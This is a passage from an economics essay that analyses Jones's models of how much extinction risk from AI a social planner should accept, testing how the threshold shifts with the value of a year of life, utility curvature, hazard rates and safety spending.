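Other evidence suggests that the usual figures are far too high. Researchers may be reluctant to report a VSL that is negative or close to zero, and journals may be reluctant to print one, which would leave mostly the larger estimates in print. Economists test for this by comparing precise studies with imprecise ones. Without selective reporting, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly on both sides of the precise ones, so if they are mostly higher, the low ones were probably left unpublished. According to the OECD, Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012) found that correcting for this lowers the average from wage studies by 70 to 80%, and Masterman and Viscusi (2020) found a reduction of 90% for surveys. A cut of 70 to 80% would reduce a VSL of $10 million to $2–3 million and put v at around 1. A cut of 90% would put v below a half.

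The OECD doesn't make this correction and knows of no official guidance that does. Its main objection is that the test assumes the size of an estimate is unrelated to its precision. Estimates from groups with a truly high VSL usually have larger margins of error because the numbers are bigger, so the test can indicate missing studies when there are none. Many surveys also use methods that rule out negative answers, which makes the results look lopsided even if nobody has withheld results. Still, some exaggeration in the published estimates seems likely, which is a good reason to give weight to values of v below 4.

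The lowest well-known estimate comes from *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life* (Greenberg, Greenstone, Ryan and Yankovich, 2021), a study of about 430,000 US Army soldiers who were deciding whether to re-enlist between 2002 and 2010. The army varied its bonuses over time and between occupations, and the risk of death also varied, so the economists could see how much extra money it took to keep soldiers in more dangerous work. They estimated an average VSL of $500,000 to $900,000, which would put v between 0.2 and 0.4 over 40 equal years at average consumption.

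The design is strong because both pay and risk vary widely, and the result may well be right for those soldiers. It is less useful as an estimate for everyone, because people who join an army in wartime are unusually willing to face danger. Some of them also value the service itself, which in a model of pay and risk would look like placing a low value on their lives.

There is also an argument that v can't plausibly be below 1 for anyone. Jones credits it to Sherwin Rosen, whose 1988 paper also made the point about the intercept. Someone would surely give up a year's consumption in order to have a year's consumption. More formally, each dollar of consumption adds at least as much utility as the last one does, so all the dollars together add at least c · u′(c). If a year with no consumption is no worse than being dead, then

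u(c) ≥ c · u′(c)

and dividing both sides by c · u′(c) gives v ≥ 1.

The condition about having no consumption matters here because Jones's function doesn't satisfy it when γ is 1 or more. Utility then falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so v can mathematically be below 1 in his model, but this has strange consequences. Even with v at 1, if γ is 2, everyone who consumes less than half the American average would be better off dead. With v at 2, the cut-off is a third of the average, which is still hard to believe.

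Rosen's floor therefore rules out the army estimate and the 90% correction as values for the whole population. It only just allows the corrected wage studies.

### Whether v is the same for rich and poor

A single value of v can't reflect differences in income, because v rises with consumption in Jones's function, at a rate that depends on the curvature, γ. With γ at 2 and an intercept of 7, v is 6 at average American consumption, 2.5 at half the average and 13 at twice the average. Jones notes that poor people would therefore be more willing than rich people to risk their lives for higher living standards.

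Economists can check this against the income elasticity of the VSL, which is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1%. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a set of slides by an economist at the New York Fed, shows that in models like Jones's the elasticity equals

γ + 1/v

With a curvature γ of 2 and v of 6, the income elasticity of the VSL is about 2.2. Lashkari cites estimates between 0.5 and 1, which would imply a γ of only 0.3 to 0.8. Kearsley and the OECD both use an elasticity of 1, which makes the VSL the same multiple of income for everyone, so v doesn't change as people get richer.

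This is awkward for anyone who takes v from the VSL literature and then sets γ at 2, since the same literature suggests a curvature below 1. Some evidence points to higher values. The OECD says the elasticity may be higher in poorer countries and recommends testing a value of 1.5 there. It also cites Hammitt and colleagues, who repeated a survey in China after 11 years and found that the VSL had risen 25-fold, which implies an elasticity of 3. Comparisons between richer and poorer people at one time may also be a poor guide to how a society's VSL changes as it grows richer. But most of the evidence supports a value closer to 1 than to 2.

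A v based on American data could be too high for the world as a whole if γ is 2, and about right if the elasticity is 1. Since extinction would kill everyone, a planner who believes in the higher curvature has a reason to consider values of v well below 6.

### Values in earlier economic models

Economists were using intercepts like Jones's long before the debate about AI, and their choices offer another comparison. The intercepts depend on the units of consumption and on the curvature, so the comparison has to use the v that each one implies.

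Becker, Philipson and Soares (2005), in *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality*, wanted to include longer lives in measures of world inequality. Their yearly utility function was

c^0.2/0.2 − 16.2

with c in dollars. At an American income of about $26,000, the first term is 38.3, so yearly utility is 22.1. One more dollar multiplied by income, u′(c) · c, is 7.7, and dividing gives a v of 2.9. The intercept is negative even though life is clearly worth living, because with a curvature of 0.8 the first term is already positive.

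Hall and Jones set the intercept of their utility function so that a person in their late thirties had a value of a statistical life of $3 million in 2000. Such a person had about 40 years left to live, so each year was worth about $75,000. Annual consumption was roughly $25,000, which makes v around 3.

Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, compared living standards between countries using logarithmic utility and a VSL of $6 million. They measured consumption relative to the American average and got an intercept of 5. With logarithmic utility, v at average consumption equals the intercept, so v is close to 5, or slightly less because their function also subtracts something for time spent working.

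All three are below 6. They aren't independent evidence, since they are based on VSLs taken earlier from the same wage studies and surveys. But they show that Jones's figure for the AI problem is at the high end of what economists had previously assumed, and that he could have chosen 3 without surprising anyone in the field.

### A working range of 2 to 12

A range from 2 to 12 covers most of the evidence. The lower end is close to the lowest value Jones tests and a little below 2.9, the value implied by the health department's low VSL over 40 equal years. It allows for some publication bias, since halving the OECD's $8.5 million would give a v of 1.9. The upper end is just above the value of about 11 implied by the official VSLs at a 3% discount rate, which allows for the possibility that wages understate the compensation most people would need to accept a risk.

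The army estimate, the full corrections for publication bias and the bottom of Banzhaf's interval fall below the range. The health department's highest VSL at a 3% discount rate (16.6) and its central VSL at 7% (18.4) fall above it. Extending the range to include the high values would require a very large VSL or a discount rate that few people apply to their own lives. Extending it downwards would require a planner to believe that a large share of Americans are barely better off alive than dead.

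The values within the range aren't equally likely. Recent research on the VSL points to a v between 3 and 7, depending on the discount rate, and the official values point to a v between 6 and 11. Jones's 6 is where the two ranges overlap, so it is a sensible baseline. A planner who relies mainly on the newer studies and follows the timing in Jones's model would choose a value closer to 4.

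## How far the threshold moves when the value of life changes

With a curvature (γ) of 2, a planner who sets the value of a year of life (v) at 2 would accept up to a 12% risk of extinction for 10% growth, while one who sets it at 12 would accept less than 3%. The table gives the tolerable risk across this range. Jones published thresholds only for a v of 6, so the other columns apply his formula to other values. They use his baseline rates: an effective discount rate of 2%, ordinary growth of 2%, and no effect of AI on mortality.

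| What AI delivers | γ | v = 2 | v = 4.5 | v = 6 | v = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 1 | 57.1% | 42.1% | 36.4% | 23.5% |
| 10% growth | 1.5 | 22.2% | 12.9% | 10.3% | 5.7% |
| 10% growth | 2 | 11.8% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth | 3 | 4.9% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Singularity | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Singularity | 1.5 | 33.3% | 20.5% | 16.7% | 9.5% |
| Singularity | 2 | 16.7% | 9.1% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
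| Singularity | 3 | 6.7% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 1.3% |

A VSL of $10 million and recent American consumption correspond to the column for 4.5. With γ at 2, using that column raises the threshold for 10% growth from 4.9% to 6.3%. Updating this one input, which has nothing to do with AI, therefore raises the tolerable risk by more than a quarter.

At the baseline rates, the formula for 10% growth is short enough to try other values of v by hand:

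- γ = 1: δ* = 4/(v + 5)
- γ = 2: δ* = 1/(3v + 2.5)
- γ = 3: δ* = 1/(8.25v + 3.75)

### Why doubling the value of life nearly halves the threshold

In the formula δ* = G/(L + G), raising v by 1 adds 50 to the total, L + G, and nothing to G. With γ at 2, the total is 50v + 41.7, so when v is 6, 50v makes up 300 of the 342. Doubling v therefore nearly doubles the total and lowers the threshold from 4.9% to 2.6%. With γ at 3, v accounts for even more of the total, and doubling it lowers the threshold from 1.9% to 1.0%.

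With logarithmic utility the total is 50v + 250, and G makes up 200 of the 250. When v is 6, the total is 550, of which only 300 depends on v. Doubling v therefore raises the total only to 850, and the threshold falls by about a third, from 36% to 24%.

This response is smaller partly because it is measured in probability, which cannot exceed 100%. The logarithmic planner accepts extinction-to-survival odds of 4 to 3 when v is 2 and 4 to 13 when v is 12, a change by a factor of 4.3, compared with 5 when γ is 2. The logarithmic planner therefore responds almost as strongly to the value of life, but when v is 2 it accepts a bet that humanity is more likely to lose than win.

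When γ is 2 or more, the threshold is nearly inversely proportional to v, so changes in v move it most when v is low. With γ at 2, raising v from 2 to 3 lowers the threshold from 11.8% to 8.7%, but raising it from 11 to 12 lowers the threshold only from 2.8% to 2.6%. It therefore matters more whether the usual VSLs are too high than whether they are too low. If publication bias has doubled the OECD's American figure, the correct v is 1.9 instead of 3.8, and the threshold is 12.2% instead of 7.2%. If estimating the official VSL from wages has halved it, the correct v is 12.6 instead of 6.3, and the threshold is 2.5% instead of 4.7%.

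A planner who is unsure of v should calculate the threshold from the average value of v, because the planner maximises expected utility and L rises linearly with v. Suppose that v is equally likely to be 2 or 12, and γ is 2. The average is 7, which gives a threshold of 4.3%. Working out a threshold for each value and averaging them would wrongly give 7.2%. The higher value of life gets more weight because, if it is the true one, extinction destroys far more.

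### Value of life against curvature

Raising v from 2 to 12 changes the threshold for 10% growth by a factor of 2.4 with logarithmic utility (γ = 1), 4.5 with γ at 2, and 5.1 with γ at 3. Raising γ from 1 to 3 with v held at 6 changes the threshold by a factor of 19.

Curvature matters far more than the value of life only if the comparison includes logarithmic utility (γ = 1). Most of the 19-fold change happens between curvatures of 1 and 2, where the threshold falls by a factor of 7.5. Between 2 and 3 it falls by a factor of only 2.6. Over the range from 1.5 to 3, curvature changes the threshold about 5.5-fold, roughly as much as v does. So the value of life matters less than curvature for someone who takes logarithmic utility seriously, but it is the larger source of uncertainty for someone who is sure that γ is between 2 and 3.

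The two parameters can also offset each other. A planner with a v of 2 and a γ of 3 has a threshold of 4.9%, the same as a planner with a v of 6 and a γ of 2. The first planner places much less value on being alive but also less on additional wealth, so both would make the same decision about AI with 10% growth. Similarly, a v of 2.4 with a γ of 2 gives the same 10.3% threshold as a v of 6 with a γ of 1.5.

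In a singularity, doubling γ − 1 has the same effect as doubling v on the share of the utility ceiling that present life has not reached. That share is 1/7 both when v is 6 and γ is 2 and when v is 3 and γ is 3. The threshold is 7.1% in the first case and 4.8% in the second, because ordinary growth closes the remaining gap sooner when γ is higher.

With logarithmic utility, even a generous value of life does not bring the threshold down to the commonly quoted few percent. Lowering it to 4.9% for 10% growth would require a v of 77. Over 40 equal years at a consumption of $56,000, that is a VSL of about $170 million, eight times the highest value that the US health department uses.

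Doubts about curvature raise the tolerable risk, whereas doubts about v lower it. Suppose that v is 6 and that the planner gives a 90% chance to a γ of 2 and a 10% chance to logarithmic utility, measuring both in today's marginal dollars. The expected gain is then 35 instead of 16.7, while the expected L hardly changes, so the tolerable risk roughly doubles, from 4.9% to 9.7%. For a singularity, any chance that utility is logarithmic makes the expected gain infinite and raises the threshold to 100%. Avoiding that result requires either ruling out the logarithmic case completely or refusing to average over utility functions in this way.

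### Limits that need no exact value of life

Some conclusions require only a lower limit on v, such as Rosen's floor of 1. In a singularity with γ at 2 and the baseline rates, the threshold is

δ* = 1/(1 + v) × 1/2

which is 25% when v is 1 and lower for every higher value. Slower growth is worth less than infinite consumption, and a higher curvature makes extra consumption worth less. So nobody whose γ is at least 2 should accept more than a 25% risk of extinction for the sake of consumption, however much of it AI could provide. With 10% growth, the limit is 18%. With γ at 3, the limits are 11% for a singularity and 8% for 10% growth.

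If the economy would stagnate without AI, the factor of 1/2 for ordinary growth would be 1 and the limit would be 50%. No discount rate or ordinary growth rate above zero can raise the limit further. These limits assume that AI neither lengthens lives nor raises the utility ceiling.

A limit of 25% rules out accepting a 50% risk of extinction in return for unlimited wealth, but it doesn't rule out a 10% risk, which is the level people mostly disagree about. Most of the evidence supports a v of 2 or more, which lowers the limit to 17% or less.

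Jones shows that when γ is 1 or less, a singularity justifies any risk short of certain extinction, so changing v doesn't move the threshold. If the curvature is slightly higher, with γ at 1.01, the singularity threshold is still 97% when v is 2 and 88% when v is 12.

If γ is 0.8 or less, a planner who believes that consumption will grow at 10% a year forever should accept any risk short of certainty, whatever v is, even without a singularity. With γ at 0.8, the utility that comes from consumption is proportional to c^0.2, so it grows at 2% a year, which cancels the 2% discount rate. Every future year then adds at least as much to the total as the one before, and the total is infinite.

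This result matters because some estimates of γ are that low. Lashkari derived curvatures of 0.3 to 0.8 from the way the VSL varies with income. Someone who took both v and γ from the literature on the VSL would therefore accept almost certain extinction in return for 10% growth. It seems more sensible to conclude that the curvature people show when choosing between jobs is a poor guide to the value of consumption thousands of times higher than today's.

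### People with different incomes

In Jones's utility function, v rises with consumption whenever γ is 1 or more, so richer people have lower thresholds. The next table applies the formula to three people with the same intercept but different levels of consumption. Each person's consumption grows at 2% a year without AI and 10% with it.

| Consumption compared with the American average | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
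|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 39% (v = 5.3) | 10% (v = 2.5) | 7.7% (v = 1.1) |
| Average | 36% (v = 6) | 4.9% (v = 6) | 1.9% (v = 6) |
| Twice | 34% (v = 6.7) | 2.4% (v = 13) | 0.5% (v = 25.5) |

Income hardly changes the tolerable risk under logarithmic utility, but when γ is 3, the poorest of the three would accept 16 times as much risk as the richest. Jones therefore expects people in the poorest countries and low-income Americans to feel very differently about using AI than people who are rich or very risk-averse.

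The formula gives implausible results for people much poorer than the average American. With γ at 2 and an intercept of 7, someone who consumes one-fourteenth of the American average, or about $2,900 a year, has an L of zero even with the prospect of ordinary growth, and would accept any risk short of certain death. With γ at 3, the formula implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than 28% of the American average.

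Córdoba and Ripoll (2013), in *Beyond Expected Utility in the Economics of Health and Longevity*, object to this way of valuing lives in poor countries. Economists choose the intercept to match American VSLs and then apply it everywhere, which makes life "a bad rather than a good" for a sizable part of the world's population. They point out that even the function used by Becker, Philipson and Soares, with a curvature below 1, implies that over a billion people would not value being alive.

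The evidence from India contradicts this. According to Córdoba and Ripoll, studies of Indian manufacturing workers in 1990, who earned an average of about $778 a year, put their VSL at around $1 million. Spread evenly over 40 years, that would make v about 32, more than five times Jones's American value. The true figure is probably much lower, because economists outside the United States tend to regard American VSLs as the normal result and may not publish estimates that fall far below them. But a γ of 2 and an American intercept imply a negative v at this income, so any positive figure would contradict them.

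*Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) provides more systematic evidence, combining 953 estimates from 68 studies of wages. When income rises by 1%, it estimates that the VSL rises by 0.5% to 0.7% in the United States and by slightly more than 1% in other countries. If the VSL rises less than in proportion to income, v falls as people get richer, whereas Jones's function implies that v rises.

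Suppose that the VSL rises by 0.6% for each 1% rise in income, that v is 6 at the average American income, and that each person's intercept is set to match their v. Someone with twice the average income then has a v of 4.5, and someone with half the average has a v of 7.9. With γ at 2, the richer person accepts more risk, with a threshold of 6.2% compared with 3.8% for the poorer person.

A few studies suggest otherwise. Viscusi and Masterman mention one by Costa and Kahn, which followed American workers' incomes over several decades and found that the VSL rose by 1.5% to 1.7% for each 1% rise in income. This may be the better guide to how cautious people will be after decades of growth. Studies of people with different incomes at the same time are more relevant for comparing rich and poor people alive now, and they give little support to the idea that poor people value their lives less,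 relative to what they consume, than rich people do.

The marginal-utility argument can still be right, since an extra thousand dollars surely matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. But the threshold depends on how the whole gain compares with the whole of life. If a poor person values both more highly relative to income, their threshold may be about the same as a rich person's.

### Differences between countries

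Chevalier (2025) notes in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's spending paper, that GDP per person and VSLs in Europe are both about half the American level. If European consumption is also about half as high, v is the same in both places, and a European government should have the same threshold as an American one. With γ at 2 and a common intercept, Jones's function would instead predict a European VSL only 21% as large as the American one and a European threshold of 10% rather than 4.9%.

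There is less evidence for poorer countries. Viscusi and Masterman recommend a VSL of $107,000 for low-income countries, $420,000 for lower-middle-income ones and $1.2 million for upper-middle-income ones. But because most countries have no reliable studies of their own, they scaled an American VSL of $9.6 million in proportion to income. This scaling gives every country the same v, so the figures can't show whether poor countries would accept more risk.

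Chevalier nevertheless worries about how countries will behave. If the United States and other rich countries pay for AI safety research, others may rely on it and contribute nothing. If the United States instead accepts costly limits on developing AI, countries with more to gain from immediate growth may respond by taking more risks, which would undermine the effort. She sees a precedent in asteroid defence. Europe and the United States cover similar shares of the Earth's surface, so they face a similar risk of being hit, but Europe spends about half as much per person on prevention, in line with its lower VSL. Other countries spend almost nothing.

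Suppose that γ is 2, all countries share the American intercept, and an AI carries a 7% risk of extinction. A country at the American average would reject the AI, but a country at half that average would adopt it. Extinction would kill the citizens of both, so the country with the highest threshold decides for everyone if it can build the AI.

This problem can occur even when values don't differ. A government that counts only its own citizens gets the same threshold as Jones's planner, because population cancels out of both L and G. But if the country keeps the gains to itself, the rest of the world bears the risk and gets nothing. Suppose a country with 4% of the world's people, about the American share, adopts an AI that raises only its own growth to 10%. With γ at 2 and the same L of 325 for everyone, the national planner would accept a risk of 4.9%, while a planner who counts the whole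 world would accept only 0.2%. This gap is larger than almost any difference that v could produce within its plausible range.

### The effect on safety spending

The value of life also affects the answer in Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending. In that model, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of this risk, and no amount of spending could eliminate more than half. The baseline value of life is $10 million, and people care only about their own lives, not about future generations.

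With a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, Jones finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of its GDP on safety every year for ten years. Halving the VSL to $5 million cuts this to 8.3%, and raising it to $15 million increases it to 20.2%. The 15.8% and 8.3% figures are the same in the January and March 2025 drafts.

With his baseline inputs, the best share of GDP to spend, s, solves

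e^(6.93s) = 0.94 × v × (1 − s)²

where v is the VSL in years of consumption divided by 40, or 4.5 in the baseline. The number 0.94 combines the size of the avoidable risk, the effectiveness of spending and the ten-year wait. The left side rises with s because each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. The right side falls because people who have already given up a lot of consumption find it harder to give up more.

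Solving this for other values of v gives a share of 7% when v is 2, 19% when v is 6 and 26% when v is 12. The best share rises almost fourfold across the working range, nearly as large a change as in the tolerable risk when γ is 2. The two move in opposite directions because a higher value of life makes the planner less willing to take a risk but more willing to pay to reduce it.

Optimal spending drops to zero only when v is about 1.1 or lower, which corresponds to a VSL of about $2.4 million. At a v of 1.2, spending 1% of GDP is already worthwhile. The case for spending at least that much therefore holds for any plausible VSL, as long as Jones is right about the danger and how much spending can reduce it.

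Those two assumptions are harder to defend than the VSL. The formula multiplies the risk by the value of life, so halving the initial risk to 0.5% has the same effect as halving the value of life, and cuts the best share to 8.3%. If spending could eliminate only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the best share would be 5.9%. When Jones varied all these inputs at random, with VSLs between $5 million and $15 million, the best share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

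Curvature largely determines the answer to the one-time gamble but has little effect on spending. With the value of life fixed at 180 years of consumption, the best share to spend is 18% for logarithmic utility and 14% for a γ of 3. The shares are close because the planner is weighing lives against consumption near today's level, as people do when they accept or refuse a dangerous job. Deciding whether to adopt AI requires valuing consumption at 50 or 20,000 times that level, where different curvatures lead to very different answers.

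## When the risk builds up for as long as AI is used

In Jones's other set-up, the planner chooses how many years, T, to use AI. Each year of use adds growth, g, and a risk of extinction, h. The value of a year of life, v, determines when the planner stops.

### The stopping rule

Expected utility depends on the chance of survival and on the constant consumption, c, that survivors have afterwards. It is proportional to

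e^(−hT) · u(c)

Suppose AI has already raised consumption to c. Running it a little longer brings a chance of losing u(c), at rate h, and raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g · c · u′(c). It is worth continuing as long as

h · u(c) < g · c · u′(c)

Dividing both sides by c · u′(c) gives h · v(c) < g, so the planner should stop when

v(c) = g/h

With v at 6, a 1% hazard is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, while 10% growth adds 10%, so the planner starts using AI. Jones calls g/h, the growth rate divided by the hazard, the AI benefit-cost ratio. Because the growth and the loss both affect everyone in every future year, neither the size of the population nor the discount rate changes the decision, as Markus' Academy points out.

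The planner stops eventually because v rises with consumption. Richer people get more utility from a year of life, and an extra dollar adds less to it. How fast v rises depends on the curvature. If v₀ is the value today, when c is 1, then

- γ = 1: v(c) = v₀ + log c
- γ = 2: v(c) = (v₀ + 1)c − 1
- γ = 3: v(c) = (v₀ + ½)c² − ½

With g at 10% and h at 1%, the planner runs AI until v reaches 10. Starting from 6, logarithmic utility requires log c to rise by 4, which means a 55-fold increase in consumption. If γ is 2, an increase of 57% is enough. Jones reports these results for a v of 6:

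| γ | Years of use at h = 1% | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction | Years of use at h = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | 0 |

For comparison, American GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. The planner with logarithmic utility accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for three times that increase. But if the hazard is 2%, the planner refuses to use AI at all, because g/h is then 5 and v starts at 6.

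The rule gives the best stopping time only when v rises with consumption. With γ at 0.8, inside the range that Lashkari derived, v falls towards 5 as people get richer. At a hazard of 1%, utility eventually grows by 2% a year while the chance of survival shrinks by 1% a year. Expected utility therefore keeps rising and the planner never stops using AI, even though this makes extinction certain in the end. This does not seem like a sensible policy, and the rest of the calculations use a γ of 1 or more.

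### Other values of a year of life

Jones published results only for a v of 6. The other rows of the next table come from applying his formula to other values of v, with growth still at 10%. Each cell gives the years of use and the total risk of extinction.

| v today | γ = 1, h = 1% | γ = 2, h = 1% | γ = 1, h = 2% | γ = 2, h = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 years, 55% | 13 years, 12% | 30 years, 45% | 6.9 years, 13% |
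| 3 | 70 years, 50% | 10 years, 10% | 20 years, 33% | 4.1 years, 8% |
| 4.5 | 55 years, 42% | 6.9 years, 7% | 5 years, 10% | 0.9 years, 2% |
| 6 | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% | none | none |
| 8 | 20 years, 18% | 2.0 years, 2% | none | none |
| 10 or more | none | none | none | none |

With logarithmic utility and a 1% hazard, each additional unit of v shortens the planner's use of AI by ten years. A planner with a v of 3 uses AI for 70 years, multiplies consumption by about 1,100 and accepts a 50% chance of extinction.

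Jones concludes that society should stop using AI at once if the hazard is 2%, but this holds only if v is at least 5. Dividing his $10 million VSL by more recent consumption gives a v of 4.5. The planner then instead uses AI for five years if utility is logarithmic and for less than one year if γ is 2.

The reversal makes little difference to welfare, though. With v at 4.5 and logarithmic utility, five years of AI raise expected utility by only 0.5% compared with not using it. If γ is 2, the gain is 0.1%. Someone who used AI for five years because they believed v was 4.5 would lose 2% of expected utility if v was really 6. A planner who is close to the cut-off and unsure of v therefore has more to lose by using AI than by not using it.

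If γ is 2, the total risk that the planner will accept also has a limit, whatever the growth rate and the hazard. The total depends only on v and the ratio g/h. For a v of 6, it peaks at 5.4%, when g/h is 17. The total is lower at other ratios because the planner uses a more dangerous AI less, and with a safer one, extra consumption comes to be worth little before much risk has built up. The limit rises to 6.9% for a v of 4.5 and 13% for a v of 2. With logarithmic utility, the limit is 63%, however low v is.

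### Why the answer drops to zero

In the one-time gamble, a higher v lowers the tolerable risk but never to zero, because the growth from AI is always worth some small risk. With an annual hazard, growth and danger come in a fixed proportion. The trade-off is most favorable on the first day of use, because v is lowest then. If v is already g/h or more on that day, the growth isn't worth the risk then or later, so the planner doesn't start.

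The contrast arises partly because the two calculations have different outputs. The one-time version gives the highest acceptable risk, whereas the stopping rule takes the hazard as given and gives a decision. Decisions about a one-time risk can change just as abruptly, since a planner with γ at 2 would adopt an AI with a one-time risk of 5.5% if v were 4.5 and reject it if v were 6. Under the stopping rule, the highest hazard at which the planner would start using AI is g/v, which changes smoothly with v. With growth of 10%, it is 5% a year for a v of 2, 2.2% for 4.5, 1.7% for 6 and 0.8% for 12.

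Unlike the tolerable one-time risk, this cut-off doesn't depend on the curvature of the utility function. The first day of use changes consumption only slightly, so the planner weighs lives against consumption near today's level, as in the model of safety spending. When the planner stops using AI can still depend on how much far higher consumption is worth, at least with logarithmic utility.

### Ordinary growth after AI is switched off

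Jones assumes in this set-up that consumption stops growing when AI use ends. Houlden instead lets the economy grow at 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over the years of use. With g at 10%, h at 1% and a curvature just above 1, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15.

Ordinary growth makes AI less attractive because AI then adds only 8 percentage points to growth and extinction destroys a richer future. The planner now compares the hazard with L, the value of the whole future without AI, and the discount rate matters again. With the baseline effective discount rate of 2%, the planner starts using AI only if

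- γ = 1: h < 0.08/(v + 1)
- γ = 2: h < 0.08/(2v + 1)

At a hazard of 2%, ordinary growth without AI lowers the cut-off under logarithmic utility from a v of 5 to 3, so a planner with a v of 4.5 stops using AI at once. The reversal at 4.5 therefore depends on the assumption that the economy stagnates without AI. If γ is 2, the cut-off falls to 1.5, below the whole working range of 2 to 12. Ordinary growth also undermines some of Jones's results for a hazard of 1%. With v at 6, the period of use falls from 40 years to 10 under logarithmic utility, and from 4.5 years to none if γ is 2.

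### Choosing between the two set-ups

The choice of model depends first on whether using AI for longer adds to the danger. A one-time gamble fits if a single launch settles whether humanity survives, but if every month of operation brings another chance of disaster, the model needs a risk that builds up over time.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two sources of danger, using terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, so it grows with time. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it grows with each gain in capability. Developing AI more slowly does not change the step hazard of reaching a given capability, but it adds months of state hazard.

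Jones measures his hazard per year, but it behaves more like a step hazard. Doubling both the growth rate g and the hazard h halves the years of use but leaves final consumption and total risk unchanged. The risk depends on how much consumption grows, not how long the growth takes. With g/h at 10, doubling consumption carries a 6.7% chance of extinction, whether it takes seven years or one. The stopping rule therefore also applies to a series of risky model releases, as long as each adds some growth and the planner can decline the next one.

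In Gan's model, pausing training removes the step hazard while the pause lasts, but the state hazard from existing models continues. Jones assumes that stopping brings the hazard to zero, which would require people to withdraw those models too.

Even if AI use stopped, other technologies could still cause extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object in *Existential Risk and Growth* that many models of this trade-off treat stagnation as perfectly safe. In their 2024 version, the yearly risk depends on the level of technology, so a world that stops at a dangerous level faces that risk forever. If the risk were 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction within 1,000 years would be 63%. Faster progress could lower the total risk by shortening the dangerous period, if later technology is safer. This weakens the case for stopping at once, but only if the AI would reduce the other risks by more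 than it adds.

Jones also assumes that people keep the higher consumption after they switch AI off. This is plausible for new medicines and designs, but less so for goods that AI itself produces. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe a fully automated economy whose machines people could not operate or maintain without AI, so switching AI off might return them to a primitive level of technology.

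They also expect an AI takeover of key decisions to be irreversible. In one of their scenarios, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption and nobody reduces it, so extinction is certain in the end. With a curvature of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, their planner never develops such an AI. (They also use a different zero for utility, which affects their results.)

When nobody can stop an AI once it is in use, the choice is whether to adopt it, as in the one-time gamble, but the danger continues for as long as humanity survives. The next table gives the highest annual hazard at which Jones's planner would start using AI under different assumptions. These are new calculations that use his utility function, 10% growth with AI and a 2% discount rate. Ordinary growth, in the cases that include it, is 2%.

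| Assumption | γ | v = 2 | v = 4.5 | v = 6 | v = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can be stopped, no ordinary growth | 1 or more | 5.0% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| AI can be stopped, ordinary growth | 1 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| AI can be stopped, ordinary growth | 2 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| AI cannot be stopped, ordinary growth | 1 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| AI cannot be stopped, ordinary growth | 2 | 0.25% | 0.13% | 0.10% | 0.05% |

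When γ is 2 and v is 6, being able to stop using AI raises the acceptable hazard about sixfold, from 0.10% to 0.6%. Tripling the value of life has a smaller effect than this in every row of the table.

Some current policy proposals state the risk as a rate. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives the example of a rule that keeps each company below a 1% existential risk per month, or about 12% a year. If growth were 10% a year, the stopping rule would allow this hazard only for a v below 0.83, which is less than Rosen's floor of 1. With a v of 6, growth would have to exceed 72% a year, or three times that if three companies were each at the limit.

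But the group isn't arguing that growth justifies the risk. In its example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation lowers that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Jones's planner can bring the hazard to zero by not using AI, but a government that can't stop its rivals doesn't have that option, so what matters for it is how much its own decision raises or lowers the risk.

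## When AI also lengthens lives

An AI that can raise growth to 10% a year could probably speed up medicine too. Jones therefore repeats the one-time gamble with an AI that, if humanity survives, also halves mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With 10% growth and v, the value of a year of life, set at 6, the tolerable risk rises from 4.9% to 29.0% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ is 3.

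Most of this increase comes from the extra years rather than from higher consumption. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, a planner with a γ of 2 would still accept a risk of 25.8%. If AI brought both a singularity and longer lives, the threshold would be 30.4%, barely higher than with 10% growth.

### Why the value of a year largely cancels

Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extra consumption adds less and less utility as utility nears its ceiling, but in this model an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year, apart from discounting. The planner is risking years of life to gain more years of life, so the tolerable risk hardly depends on how much money a year is worth.

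Suppose consumption stayed at today's level forever, with or without AI, so that every year had a utility of v. At an effective discount rate (R) of 2%, the future without AI is worth as much as 50 undiscounted years, or 50v. Halving mortality lowers R to 1.5%, because more people survive to enjoy the later years, and the future is then worth 66.7v. The threshold is 1 − 50v/(66.7v), which is 25% for any v.

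When consumption grows, v no longer cancels completely. With γ at 2 and 10% growth from AI, the two totals are

- without AI: 50v + 25
- with AI: 66.7v + 58

As v rises, the terms that contain it dominate both totals, and the threshold falls towards

(m₀ − m_ai)/R = 0.005/0.02 = 25%

where m₀ is mortality without AI, m_ai is mortality with it, and R is the discount rate without AI. This limit is the same for every curvature of 1 or more. The next table applies Jones's formula to other values of v, with 10% growth and mortality of 0.5%.

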